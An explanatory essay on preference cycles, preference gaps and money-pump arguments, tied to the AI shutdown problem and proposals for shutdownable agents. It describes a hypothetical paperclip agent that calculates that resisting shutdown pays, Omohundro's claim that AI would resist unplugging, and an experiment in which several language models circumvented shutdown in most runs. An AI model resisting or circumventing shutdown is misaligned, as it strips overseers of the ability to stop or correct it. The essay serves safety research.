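# Why selection may remove intransitive preferences faster than preference gaps

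## Preference cycles, preference gaps and the shutdown problem

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, whether they are people, firms, animals or computer programs. In the standard theory, an agent's preferences meet two main conditions. The first, transitivity, means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The second, completeness, means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. An agent that satisfies both, along with two further conditions about gambles, behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the option with the highest utility on average. Economists call such an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

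An agent's preferences can violate transitivity without violating completeness, or the reverse, and the two failures may not harm the agent equally. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay for trades that bring it back to where it started. An agent with a preference gap, meaning it has no settled ranking of two options, loses only in certain sequences of choices, and only if it chooses in certain ways. If training, competition and self-improvement remove traits that seriously harm an agent, they might produce agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete. This possibility matters outside decision theory because one proposal for keeping AI systems under human control relies on giving them incomplete preferences, and on those preferences lasting.

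### Preference as reliable choice

"Preference" can mean a feeling, a judgement or a habit of choosing. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines it by choice alone, which suits machines because nobody can inspect any feelings they may have. On this definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

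A lack of preference between two options may or may not survive a slight change to one of them. A sweetening of X is any option that the agent prefers to X, and a souring is any option that it disprefers to X. Suppose a customer choosing between two identical cups of coffee takes the left one on some days and the right one on others. If one cup comes with a biscuit, she always takes that cup, and if a little has been spilled from one, she always takes the other. She is indifferent between the identical cups, which means that any sweetening or souring of one, however slight, creates a preference.

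Suppose a man has two job offers, one teaching in Leeds and one running a bakery in Lisbon, and his answer about which he prefers changes from day to day. The school then adds £50 a year to its offer. He prefers the improved teaching job to the original one, but he still wavers between it and the bakery. He has a preference gap between the two jobs, because he still lacks a preference after one of them is improved. An agent's preferences are complete when it has no such gaps.

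In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Each preference is harmless alone, but the three form a cycle.

The definition of transitivity in the tea example needs to be slightly more precise. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it either prefers X to Y or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. The pizza diner breaks this rule by always choosing mushrooms over onions, when transitivity requires a weak preference for onions over mushrooms. Acyclicity, the absence of preference cycles, is a weaker condition. A diner who always chooses onions over pineapple and pineapple over mushrooms, but wavers between onions and mushrooms, has intransitive preferences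 without a cycle. The familiar stories about agents who pay and get nothing in return concern cycles.

### One failure of utility is worse than the other

The man prefers the improved teaching job (A+) to the original (A) and has no preference between the bakery (B) and either of them. Because he has only one preference, his preferences can't form a cycle. His weak preferences are also transitive, since they contain no chain that could break transitivity. The pizza diner, by contrast, has a definite preference between every pair of toppings, so her preferences over the three are complete, but they are cyclic.

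Neither the man nor the diner has a utility function in the ordinary sense. Suppose we could give each of the man's options a number u such that he prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. He has no preference between A and B, so u(A) = u(B). He has none between A+ and B, so u(A+) = u(B), and therefore u(A+) = u(A). But he prefers A+ to A, which requires u(A+) > u(A), so no such numbers exist. The diner would need u(onions) > u(pineapple) > u(mushrooms) > u(onions), which is also impossible.

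A weaker requirement on the numbers gives a reason not to call the two patterns equally irrational. If a preferred option must have a higher number, but the numbers mean nothing where the agent has no preference, the man's preferences can be represented by giving A+ a 3, A a 2 and B a 1. No numbers can represent the diner's. The man's preferences can also be represented with two scales. On a scale of security, his options might score 3 for A+, 2 for A and 1 for B, and on a scale of adventure, 3 for B, 2 for A+ and 1 for A. His choices follow if he prefers one option to another exactly when it scores higher on both scales. No set of scales can produce the diner's choices this way, because if one option beats a second on every scale, and the second beats a third on every scale, the first must also beat the third.

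The man's preferences lack negative transitivity, which requires that if X is not preferred to Y, and Y is not preferred to Z, then X is not preferred to Z. He does not prefer A+ to B, and he does not prefer B to A, but he does prefer A+ to A. With finitely many options, a utility function that assigns each option a single number can represent an agent's preferences exactly when they are negatively transitive and the agent never prefers each of two options to the other. An agent with a preference gap therefore has no such utility function, but its preferences still form a partial order.

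Terminology can hide the difference between intransitive preferences and preference gaps. Someone who records every case of wavering as indifference will report that the man prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, which violates transitivity. Under the definitions used here, the man has a preference gap, because if he were indifferent between A and B, the extra £50 would make him prefer A+ to B. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so anyone reading an experiment on "intransitive" preferences needs to know whether the experimenter tried sweetening the options.

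### Why a useful agent with complete preferences cares when it stops

In the version Thornley uses, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Ideally, the agent would have no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley gives a short proof that this ideal conflicts with completeness.

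An agent whose job is to make money is useful only if it has preferences between some futures in which shutdown comes at the same time. For example, it might prefer Long 2, in which it makes $2 before a late shutdown, to Long 1, in which it makes $1 before shutdown at the same late time. If Short is a future in which shutdown comes early, can the agent lack a preference between Short and Long 1 and also between Short and Long 2?

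If the agent has no preference between Short and Long 1, it must be indifferent between them, because its preferences are complete. Any sweetening turns indifference into preference, and Long 2 is a sweetening of Long 1, so the agent prefers Long 2 to Short. If it instead has no preference between Short and Long 2, it prefers Short to Long 1, because Long 1 is a souring of Long 2. In both cases it prefers one time of shutdown to another. With more options, this conflict arises in most pairs. If ten late-shutdown futures pay from $1 to $10, Short can tie with at most one of them, so the agent has a preference between Short and each of at least nine others.

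Thornley illustrates how a preference of that kind could lead to resistance by describing an agent that wants only paperclips. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step. It then has a 0.9 chance of being shut down immediately and a 0.1 chance of staying on for one more step and making two more. If it resists, the effort keeps it from making the first paperclip, but it then has a 0.9 chance of staying on and making two. Allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, while resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. An agent that preferred the early shutdown might instead try to get people to press the button, for instance by misbehaving.

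Without completeness, the proof fails at its first step. The agent can prefer Long 2 to Long 1 and still have no preference between Short and either of them. Thornley proposes training agents into this pattern generally, so that they have no preference between futures in which shutdown comes at different times. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have tried such training on language models and on agents that learn by trial and reward, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely above any other task, so that no amount of useful work could outweigh it.

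The proof shows that the agent has a preference about when it is shut down, but not that it will tamper with the shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to a fuller theorem of Thornley's, which uses six assumptions to get from the preference to tampering. One assumption is that the agent is indifferent to tampering itself and cares only about what follows. Thorstad's counterexample is a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running but stop on request, because it objects to defying people or takes the request as evidence that continuing would end badly. Thornley replies that a reliable aversion to tampering may be hard to train.

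The proof is still valid despite this objection, but how much it matters in practice now depends on how far one trusts the aversion. An agent with complete preferences can be safe to switch off if something else in it reliably outweighs its preference for a later shutdown. An agent with preference gaps in the right places has no such preference, so its safety does not depend on outweighing one.

Experiments have not settled how strongly AI models tend to avoid shutdown in practice. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at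 Google DeepMind explained to three models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. Much of the behaviour may therefore have come from unclear or competing instructions, and the models had nothing to gain from avoiding shutdown except finishing the maths problems.

### The claim that exploitable agents become coherent

Preference gaps can help with the shutdown problem only if they last, and an older, influential line of argument implies that they will not. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same design, whatever techniques its builders had used. Omohundro said that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, because it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, a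 traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between them forever without becoming better off by his own standards. Omohundro also predicted that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while switched off.

Yudkowsky developed this idea into a general doctrine. In his pizza example, a diner pays a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple, makes two more swaps for free, and ends up with mushrooms again and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy does strictly better. He claims that a family of theorems has the same form: an agent that avoids a given kind of self-defeating behaviour can be described as having a corresponding kind of consistency, and these kinds of consistency together amount to expected-utility maximisation.

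*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, connects this to how agents come about. Its example is someone who spends $150 on three taxi rides around San Francisco Bay and ends up where they started. The traveller or a programmer may notice the waste, but the behaviour can also disappear without anyone recognising it as irrational, if a training process rewards agents that stay put. Enough optimisation of any sort should leave no incoherence that people could predict.

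The argument is weaker against preference gaps because the losses it relies on come from cycles. Omohundro appealed to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem, but that theorem includes completeness as an axiom and does not derive it from the avoidance of losses. The Memphis traveller and the pizza diner both have cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky remarks that any of at least six consistent orderings of the toppings would stop the diner from paying to go in circles, but a partial ordering would also remove the cycle. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple and has no settled view on mushrooms has no cycle of preferences that would make them pay to return to where they started. Whether they might still go in circles depends on how they choose between options when they have no preference between them.

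Preference gaps can also lead to losses. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to a gap than his pizza example. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, which leaves her with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples, and no preference cycle is needed to explain why. It is enough that she has no settled preference at any price between two and four apples per orange and accepts every trade she is offered. The coherence argument therefore has some force against gaps, but the question is whether the pressure towards coherence is as strong on gaps as it is on cycles.

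The Arbital entry allows for two exceptions. An incoherence might persist if it did the agent no damage, because removing it would not be worth even a little computing power. It might also persist if the process that made the agent was sure to overlook it and the agent, once made, tolerated it too. Preference gaps may fit both exceptions, but how well they fit depends on the source of the pressure towards coherence. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three sources: the process that produces an agent may favour coherence, coherent agents may outcompete others, and an agent may have reason to reform itself.

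Training is the route most relevant to present AI systems. Reward changes what an agent does in the situations it meets during training, so training has no reason to correct a defect that doesn't reduce reward there. But developers could penalise incoherence directly. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes offering a language model a budget at varying prices and penalising it according to how far the budgets would have to shrink before its purchases fitted some utility function. The penalty is zero exactly when they already fit. A preference cycle would be penalised, and a gap could be too. Suppose a model buys bread when it could have had the cheese with money to spare, and next time buys cheese when it could have had the bread with money to spare. A gap between bread and cheese permits these choices, but they fit no utility function that values having more. Whether training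 leaves gaps in place therefore depends partly on the developers.

Omohundro pointed out that business rivals and natural selection can put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are exploiting at the time. Anyone who discovers a circular preference can exploit it, but a preference gap comes under no such pressure until a rival finds a way to profit from it.

Self-modification could close more preference gaps than other forms of selection. Omohundro argued that an AI system that examines its own workings will consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody has yet exploited, and will remove them if this does not take too many resources. If so, a gap might close merely because some conceivable series of offers would exploit it. In an example from Grace, an agent starts out treating a red ball as neither better nor worse than any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen.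 Grace guesses that pressure for coherence would move the agent towards valuing the red ball at exactly twelve blue balls. Grace calls the starting point indifference, but a lack of preference that persists from ten blue balls to fifteen is a preference gap, so the guess implies that the gap would close. Grace is cautious about how strong such incentives are. People still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which most people's answers fit no single utility function, although biological and cultural evolution could have corrected this over hundreds of thousands of years.

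## How a preference cycle loses money

The pressure on an agent to give up a preference cycle depends on how much the agent loses by having it. The usual example is an academic negotiating for a job, from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A department head can offer Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one because he thinks the extra prestige is worth more than the $500 difference in salary, and he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title.

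### Seventy-five dollars a round

The department head knows these preferences and offers to exchange Mr. S.'s assistant professorship for the associate one for $25. Mr. S. accepts, then pays another $25 for the full professorship. The department head then remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too. Davidson and colleagues end the example there, but a third $25 payment would put Mr. S. back where he started, $75 poorer.

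His preferences are the same as before, so the department head can begin again. Ten rounds cost Mr. S. $750, and eighty cost him $6,000, the whole salary of the job he is negotiating for. If he never notices what is happening, the rounds continue until his money runs out or his losses change his preferences. A poorer Mr. S. might start to rank the jobs by salary alone, and his preferences would then no longer form a cycle.

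The fee also has to be smaller than what each of the three trades is worth to him. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that such a fee always exists, because anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin and so would pay something for it. Without this assumption, Mr. S. could protect himself by never paying for anything.

An agent can have a preference cycle without being confused. Mr. S. gets his by treating a difference of $500 as minor and a difference of $1,000 as decisive, which many people might do. Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that an agent that follows the majority of its considerations can also end up with a cycle. With a hundred options and a hundred considerations, it can prefer each option after the first to the one before it, by ninety-nine considerations to one, and still prefer the first to the hundredth by the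 same margin.

### Pumps that work on an agent with foresight

Mr. S. loses his money because he judges each offer without considering the ones that will follow. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who saw where the trades were leading would refuse them. Being outwitted by someone with more information is not a sign of irrationality, so a money pump shows that something is wrong with Mr. S.'s preferences only if it works even when he knows the department head's whole plan.

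The classic pump fails this test. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, analyse a version in which Mr. S. starts as a full professor. The department head will offer to move him to assistant professor, from there to associate professor, and then back to full professor, charging $25 for the last move only. Mr. S. reasons by backward induction. He knows that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers the full professorship less $25 to the associate one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship less $25, and he would rather stay an assistant professor. He will refuse the second offer, so he can safely accept the first. He ends up with a job he prefers to his original one, without paying anything.

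In 1997 Rabinowicz found that a more persistent department head could defeat this defence. Mr. S. now starts with the assistant professorship, each trade costs $25, and there are three meetings. If he refuses an offer, the department head repeats it at the next meeting. What he ends up with depends only on how many offers he accepts:

| Offers accepted | Final job | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant professor | $0 |
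| 1 | Associate professor | $25 |
| 2 | Full professor | $50 |
| 3 | Assistant professor | $75 |

Mr. S. prefers each row in this table to the one above it, so he will accept whatever trade he is offered at the last meeting. At the second meeting he knows that refusing would not stop the trading and would only leave him one row higher. The same holds at the first meeting, where he is in effect choosing between two trades and three. He prefers the result of three, so he knowingly pays $75 for the job he already had.

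This reasoning has a weak point. To decide at the first meeting, Mr. S. must predict how he would behave after a refusal that he himself considers irrational. Someone who has just acted irrationally might do so again, and then the prediction is worthless. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed what they call the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this difficulty. Mr. S. starts with the full professorship and faces up to three offers:

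1. He may pay $25 to keep the full professorship. If he pays, there are no more offers. If he refuses, he keeps the job and hears the second offer.
2. He may swap the full professorship for the associate one, free of charge. If he accepts, there are no more offers. If he refuses, he hears the third.
3. He may swap the full professorship for the assistant one, also free of charge. The offers then end, whatever he decides.

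He could keep the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. But he would accept the third, because he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant professorships, and he would choose the associate one. The first offer is then a choice between the associate professorship and the full professorship less $25. He prefers the full professorship even at that price, so he pays.

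Accepting any offer ends the sequence, so he never has to rely on his own rationality after making a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. He would then reach the second offer still confident in his own rationality, and would take the associate professorship. But he likes that job less than the full professorship minus $25, so it was not rational to refuse the first offer.

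Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the scheme to cycles of any length and to very large sums. Suppose Mr. S. would always pay one cent more for the job he prefers, however much both jobs already cost him. The department head can then plan a series of offers. The last is the assistant professorship for one cent, the one before it is the associate professorship for two cents, and so on back to the first, which is to keep the full professorship for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, Mr. S. accepts the first offer. The series contains 100,000,002 offers, and few people's preferences about jobs would stay the same at every price up to a million dollars, so the $25 version is better evidence of what a cycle might cost a real agent.

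A cycle can also keep an agent from gaining money, even when nobody profits from it. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) gives an example. Suppose that Mr. S. is a full professor. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate to the assistant, but he prefers the assistant to the full, even if the full comes with a $25 bonus. He is offered three swaps in order: full for associate, associate for assistant, and assistant for full with the bonus. Any refusal ends the sequence. He foresees that he would refuse the last swap, so accepting the second would leave him an assistant professor. He would therefore refuse the second too, which means that accepting the first would leave him an associate professor, so he refuses it. He keeps the full professorship but misses the bonus he would have received by accepting all three swaps. An agent with foresight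 who ranked the jobs by prestige, and so had no cycle, would have collected the $25.

### What the losses prove

Gustafsson regards preferences as irrational if they would force an agent into self-defeating choices in some possible situation, however unlikely. This is a defensible view of rationality, but it is not meant to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects, and selection acts only on losses that agents actually suffer. The money pumps that work even on agents who use backward induction establish that foresight alone does not protect an agent with cyclic preferences. The strength of selection against those preferences depends on how often the agent's environment contains anything like these pumps.

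Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic agents are exploitable but doubts that this proves them irrational. A couple might own a painting, X, that either partner can trade. The wife prefers painting Y to X and X to painting Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A dealer can charge the wife a small fee to swap X for Y, charge the husband to swap Y for Z, and charge the wife again to swap Z for X. The couple have then paid three fees for their own painting, although neither partner has cyclic preferences and each made sensible decisions. Rabinowicz thinks that a single person at different times can resemble the couple, making decisions that are each rational at the time but together lose money. Resolute choice would avoid the loss, but Rabinowicz considers such self-control desirable, not rationally required. The couple still lose money, and the dealer has good reason to repeat the trades. If selection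 removes agents that lose money, it will act on them whether or not they are irrational.

The objection in Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) matters more for selection. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and showed that behaviour can meet this definition without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behaviour can also satisfy a requirement they call maximal opportunism, so an agent can be safe from money pumps without passing up opportunities. They could derive choices that follow a consistent ordering only by adding two further conditions.

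An agent might keep a cycle of preferences and still avoid the pump by following a simple rule. Suppose that Mr. S. refuses any job he likes less than one he has already held during the negotiation. Starting as an assistant professor, he pays $25 to become an associate professor. He then refuses the full professorship because he would rather have his original job, so he pays the department head only once, for a job he prefers. When he chooses between any two of the jobs with no earlier trades, his choices still form a cycle. A process that penalised only the losses might therefore produce such a rule and leave those pairwise choices cyclic.

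A cyclic agent can also waste money without making anyone else richer. In a sequence devised by John Cantwell, the agent ends up paying for something it could have had for free, whatever it chooses at the start. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, who cite Ahmed (2016), *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, on this point, do not count the sequence as exploitation. The agent may pay for an option it prefers to the one it started with, and the trader may have to hand over something valuable to collect the fee. Rivals therefore have little reason to seek out the agent for such trades. Training could still penalise the waste, because it does not need to profit from the agent's mistakes.

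### A menu with no acceptable option

Davidson and colleagues gave another argument against cycles before they mentioned any fees. They suggested that a rational choice from a menu is one to which the agent prefers no other option on the menu. Suppose that the department head offers Mr. S. all three jobs at once and asks him to take one. He prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the associate. Whichever job he takes, he would rather have another, so no choice meets the standard, even though nobody is trying to exploit him.

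An agent is guaranteed an acceptable option in every finite menu exactly when its preferences are acyclic. Suppose an agent with acyclic preferences starts with any option on the menu and keeps moving to one it prefers until it prefers nothing else. It can never return to an earlier option, because that would complete a cycle, so it makes at most n − 1 moves on a menu of n options and stops at an acceptable one. If an agent's preferences contain a cycle, it has no acceptable option when the menu consists of exactly the options in that cycle.

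The guarantee requires neither transitivity nor completeness. The man who wavers between teaching in Leeds and running a bakery in Lisbon might choose among the original teaching job, the improved one and the bakery. The improved teaching job and the bakery are both acceptable, because he prefers no other available option to either of them.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, disputes whether an agent with cyclic preferences is stuck, because preferences between pairs of options need not determine what the agent chooses from all three. In an example Levy borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but not when the alternative is sightseeing. With all three on offer, he may happily go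 to Rome, because he now sees that choice as cultured rather than cowardly.

Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a justified choice from all its members, and vicious if it cannot. Maurice's cycle is benign. The distinction weakens the argument from menus, because an agent may have a good rule, not revealed by its pairwise preferences, for choosing among three options. But such a rule does not protect the agent from the persistent department head, who never offers more than two things at a time. An agent that uses backward induction pays him the $75 whether its cycle is benign or vicious.

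### Why the pump supports acyclicity and not transitivity

The pumps described so far all need a cycle of definite preferences. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that the classic argument therefore doesn't establish that preferences must be transitive, since an agent can violate transitivity without such a cycle. Suppose Mr. S. resembles the diner who wavers between onions and mushrooms. He still prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate one to the assistant one, but has no preference between full and assistant. Whether a trader can exploit him depends on whether he is indifferent between those two or has a preference gap.

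If Mr. S. is indifferent between the full and assistant professorships, a trader can create a cycle by taking a dollar off the full professorship. Mr. S. now prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. But he presumably still prefers the full professorship, even with a dollar less, to the associate one, and the associate one to the assistant one. The Upfront Money Pump works on this cycle.

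Gustafsson (2010), in *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*, extended the argument by replacing the options with lotteries. In the 2022 version, three tickets each pay out one of the three jobs, depending on which of three events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Full | Associate | Assistant |
| Ticket 2 | Associate | Assistant | Full |
| Ticket 3 | Assistant | Full | Associate |

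Mr. S. prefers what ticket 1 gives him to what ticket 2 gives him in events 1 and 2, and he is indifferent in event 3, so he should prefer ticket 1. For the same reason, he should prefer ticket 2 to ticket 3, and ticket 3 to ticket 1. His preferences over the tickets form a cycle even though his preferences over the jobs do not.

Neither method works if he has a preference gap between the full and assistant professorships. The gap can remain after the loss of a dollar, so souring may not create the missing preference. The tickets fail because in event 3 he neither prefers one of the two jobs nor is indifferent between them, so the comparison no longer determines which ticket he should prefer. In the Upfront Money Pump, he can refuse to pay, refuse the associate professorship and then refuse the assistant one, without turning down a job he prefers to the one he holds. With cyclic preferences,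 refusing the last offer would mean turning down a job he prefers to the one he holds.

Gustafsson (2016) states in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore argues for completeness first, with a different pump, and then uses it as a premise in the argument for transitivity. Gustafsson does not need completeness to argue for acyclicity, or for a somewhat stronger condition that also rules out cycles containing some indifference. Under the stronger condition, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z cannot prefer Z to X, but it may still have a preference gap between X and Z, which transitivity rules out.

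Selection that works through these pumps should therefore remove cycles without necessarily making preferences transitive. A Mr. S. who always takes the higher of two neighbouring ranks, but wavers when the differences in rank and salary are both large, could survive it. He could still lose money if he is myopic and swaps the full professorship for the assistant one, because he would then pay to move up through the associate professorship and back to the full one. But he could have declined the first swap without going against any preference.

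### How much a cycle costs

The fees in these stories are arbitrary. Economists have tried to put a figure on the cost of inconsistent choices from records of what people buy. The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could extract from a shopper as a fraction of what the shopper spent. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, illustrates it with three purchases of three goods. If the purchases take place in successive weeks, the costs are as follows:

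| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prices | 11 | 8 | 15 | 1 |
| Week 2 prices | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Week 3 prices | 12 | 13 | 15 | 3 |

In week 1 the shopper paid 11 for basket 1 when basket 2 would have cost 8. In week 2 she paid 9 for basket 2 when basket 1 would have cost 7. Economists say that each basket is "revealed preferred" to the other, because she chose each one when the other cost less. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes how a trader could profit. In week 1 the trader sells her basket 1 for 11 and buys basket 2 for 8, and in week 2 sells her basket 2 for 9 and buys basket 1 for 7. The trader ends with the same stock as at the start and a profit of 3 + 2 = 5. The shopper spent 20 over the two weeks, so the index for this cycle is 5/20, or 0.25.

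For a cycle of any length, the index adds up how much more the shopper paid each week than the next basket in the cycle would have cost, then divides the sum by her total spending. Weeks 2 and 3 give (1 + 2)/24 = 0.125. All three weeks together give (3 + 1 + 3)/35 = 0.2. Weeks 1 and 3 form no cycle on their own, because basket 3 would have cost more in week 1 than she spent. Averaging the three cycles gives an index of about 0.19. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* suggests measuring the most a trader could extract in total, which in this example is the 7 from the three-week cycle.

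With more purchases, the average becomes very hard to calculate. A record of 25 purchases contains about 1.18 trillion potential cycles of length ten alone, and computing the exact average is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the record grows. Kader estimates the average by sampling sets of cycles from which all the others can be built. For the 396 households with inconsistent purchases in a set of supermarket scanner data, the estimates took seconds and were close to those that Echenique and colleagues had obtained from cycles of at most four purchases.

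The index measures how much a trader could have taken from these households, not how much anyone took. A positive index also does not establish that a shopper has cyclic preferences. Like the model that bought bread one time and cheese the next, the woman in the example may have a preference gap between baskets 1 and 2 that remains despite a saving of 3. To find out which she has, someone would have to offer her the same baskets at the same prices repeatedly and see whether her choice ever changed.

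## When a preference gap loses money

The man who wavers between teaching in Leeds and running a bakery in Lisbon has no preference cycle, but a trader can still get money out of him. Suppose an employment agency handles both jobs and he holds the teaching contract (A). The agency offers to exchange it for the bakery contract (B). If he accepts, the agency then offers to take back the bakery contract and give him the teaching job again at £50 a year less (A−), keeping the difference. He prefers A to A−, because they differ only in pay, but he wavers between B and either of them.

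If he accepts both offers, he ends up in the job he started with, earning £50 a year less. He never accepts a contract he likes less than the one he has, yet he finishes with A− when he could have kept A by refusing the first offer. Gustafsson calls this sequence of offers the Single-Souring Money Pump.

### One time in four

Suppose he tosses a coin to decide on each offer. Half the time he refuses the first offer and keeps A. A quarter of the time he accepts the first, refuses the second, and goes to Lisbon. In the remaining quarter he accepts both and loses £50 a year, so his average loss is £12.50 a year. Mr. S., by contrast, pays $25 every time he meets the Upfront Money Pump.

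How likely he is to accept both offers depends on how he chooses when he has no preference. A man who accepts nine in ten such offers will accept both 81% of the time, while a man who never returns to a job he has left will never accept both. The order of the offers matters too. If the agency first offered A− in exchange for A, he would refuse, because he prefers A. To end up with A−, he also has to judge the second offer without regard to the contract he just gave up.

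The agency takes a risk as well. When he stops at the bakery, the agency has swapped the bakery contract for the teaching contract. If the bakery contract is worth £20 a year more to the agency than the teaching one, the agency has a 25% chance of gaining £50 and a 25% chance of losing £20, an average gain of £7.50. If the bakery contract is worth £60 more, the agency loses £2.50 on average and would do better to leave him alone. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing, because the victim could rationally refuse at some step, and considers such pumps implausible as ways to exploit anyone.

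The agency can raise its chances by offering worse versions of both jobs. It puts two folders on the table, one holding B and A−, the other holding A and a bakery contract at £50 a year less (B−). The man picks a folder and then a contract from it. Each folder contains a worse version of a contract in the other, so a man who chooses by tossing coins takes a worse version half the time. Even then, the agency cannot predict which job it will have to give him.

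In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a more general result for agents whose preferences are acyclic in the stronger sense, which also rules out cycles containing some indifference. No sequence of offers whose outcomes are certain can force such an agent into a sure loss, even if the agent is myopic. It can still incur one, as the man does, but only at a step where its preferences also allowed a different choice.

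### A gain behind a swap

A gap can also make the man miss out on extra money, even when nobody is trying to take money from him. Suppose he holds A again and the agency offers him the bakery. If he accepts, the second offer is A+, the teaching job with an extra £50 a year. If he refuses, he stays with A, although two swaps would have brought him A+. If he decides by coin toss, he misses the gain half the time, because one unlucky toss is enough. If he accepts the first offer and then keeps the bakery, he has missed nothing by his own standards, because he doesn't prefer A+ to the bakery.

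In another version, he starts with the bakery, refuses A+, and accepts A when the agency offers it the following week. If he is equally likely to accept or refuse each offer, this happens one time in four. He has no preference between the bakery and A, so he doesn't end up with a job he likes less than the one he started with, but he could have had the same teaching job at better pay.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to forgo a sure gain. Petersen calls an agent opportunistic only if it neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains. Gustafsson doesn't count forgone gains as irrational, because some series of offers make everyone forgo them. Suppose each offer in an endless series adds a pound to what you hold, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a little more. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, even if your preferences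 are complete and transitive. A rival profits only when an agent accepts a sure loss, not when it forgoes a gain. But a training process that rewards money treats the two alike, because the agent ends up £50 short either way.

### Narrow gaps and unlimited ones

How much an agent can lose through a preference gap depends on how much one option can change before the agent prefers one to the other. Gustafsson notes that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifference as preference gaps would make it no easier to exploit. The risk arises when the agent still lacks a preference after one option has become worse.

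Suppose the man wavers as long as the teaching job pays no more than £400 a year below its original salary, and reliably picks the bakery if the teaching salary falls further. The agency can move him to the bakery and back, cutting the teaching salary by £50 a year each round. After eight rounds he has lost £400 a year. A ninth cut would put the salary £450 below the original, so he would keep the bakery and the scheme would end. If he tosses a coin over each offer and the agency repeats the ones he refuses, each swap takes two offers on average, so the eight rounds take about thirty-two offers. The agency could instead take the whole £400 in one round, but no more.

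This limit holds only while the cost is tied to the teaching job. If he pays a £50 fee from his savings, he is £50 poorer whichever job he takes, so he wavers between the two jobs as before. The agency could keep charging him until he ran out of savings, or until being poorer changed how he compared the jobs. A gap of limited width therefore always limits the loss in a single round, but it limits the total loss only when the losses accumulate on one of the two options.

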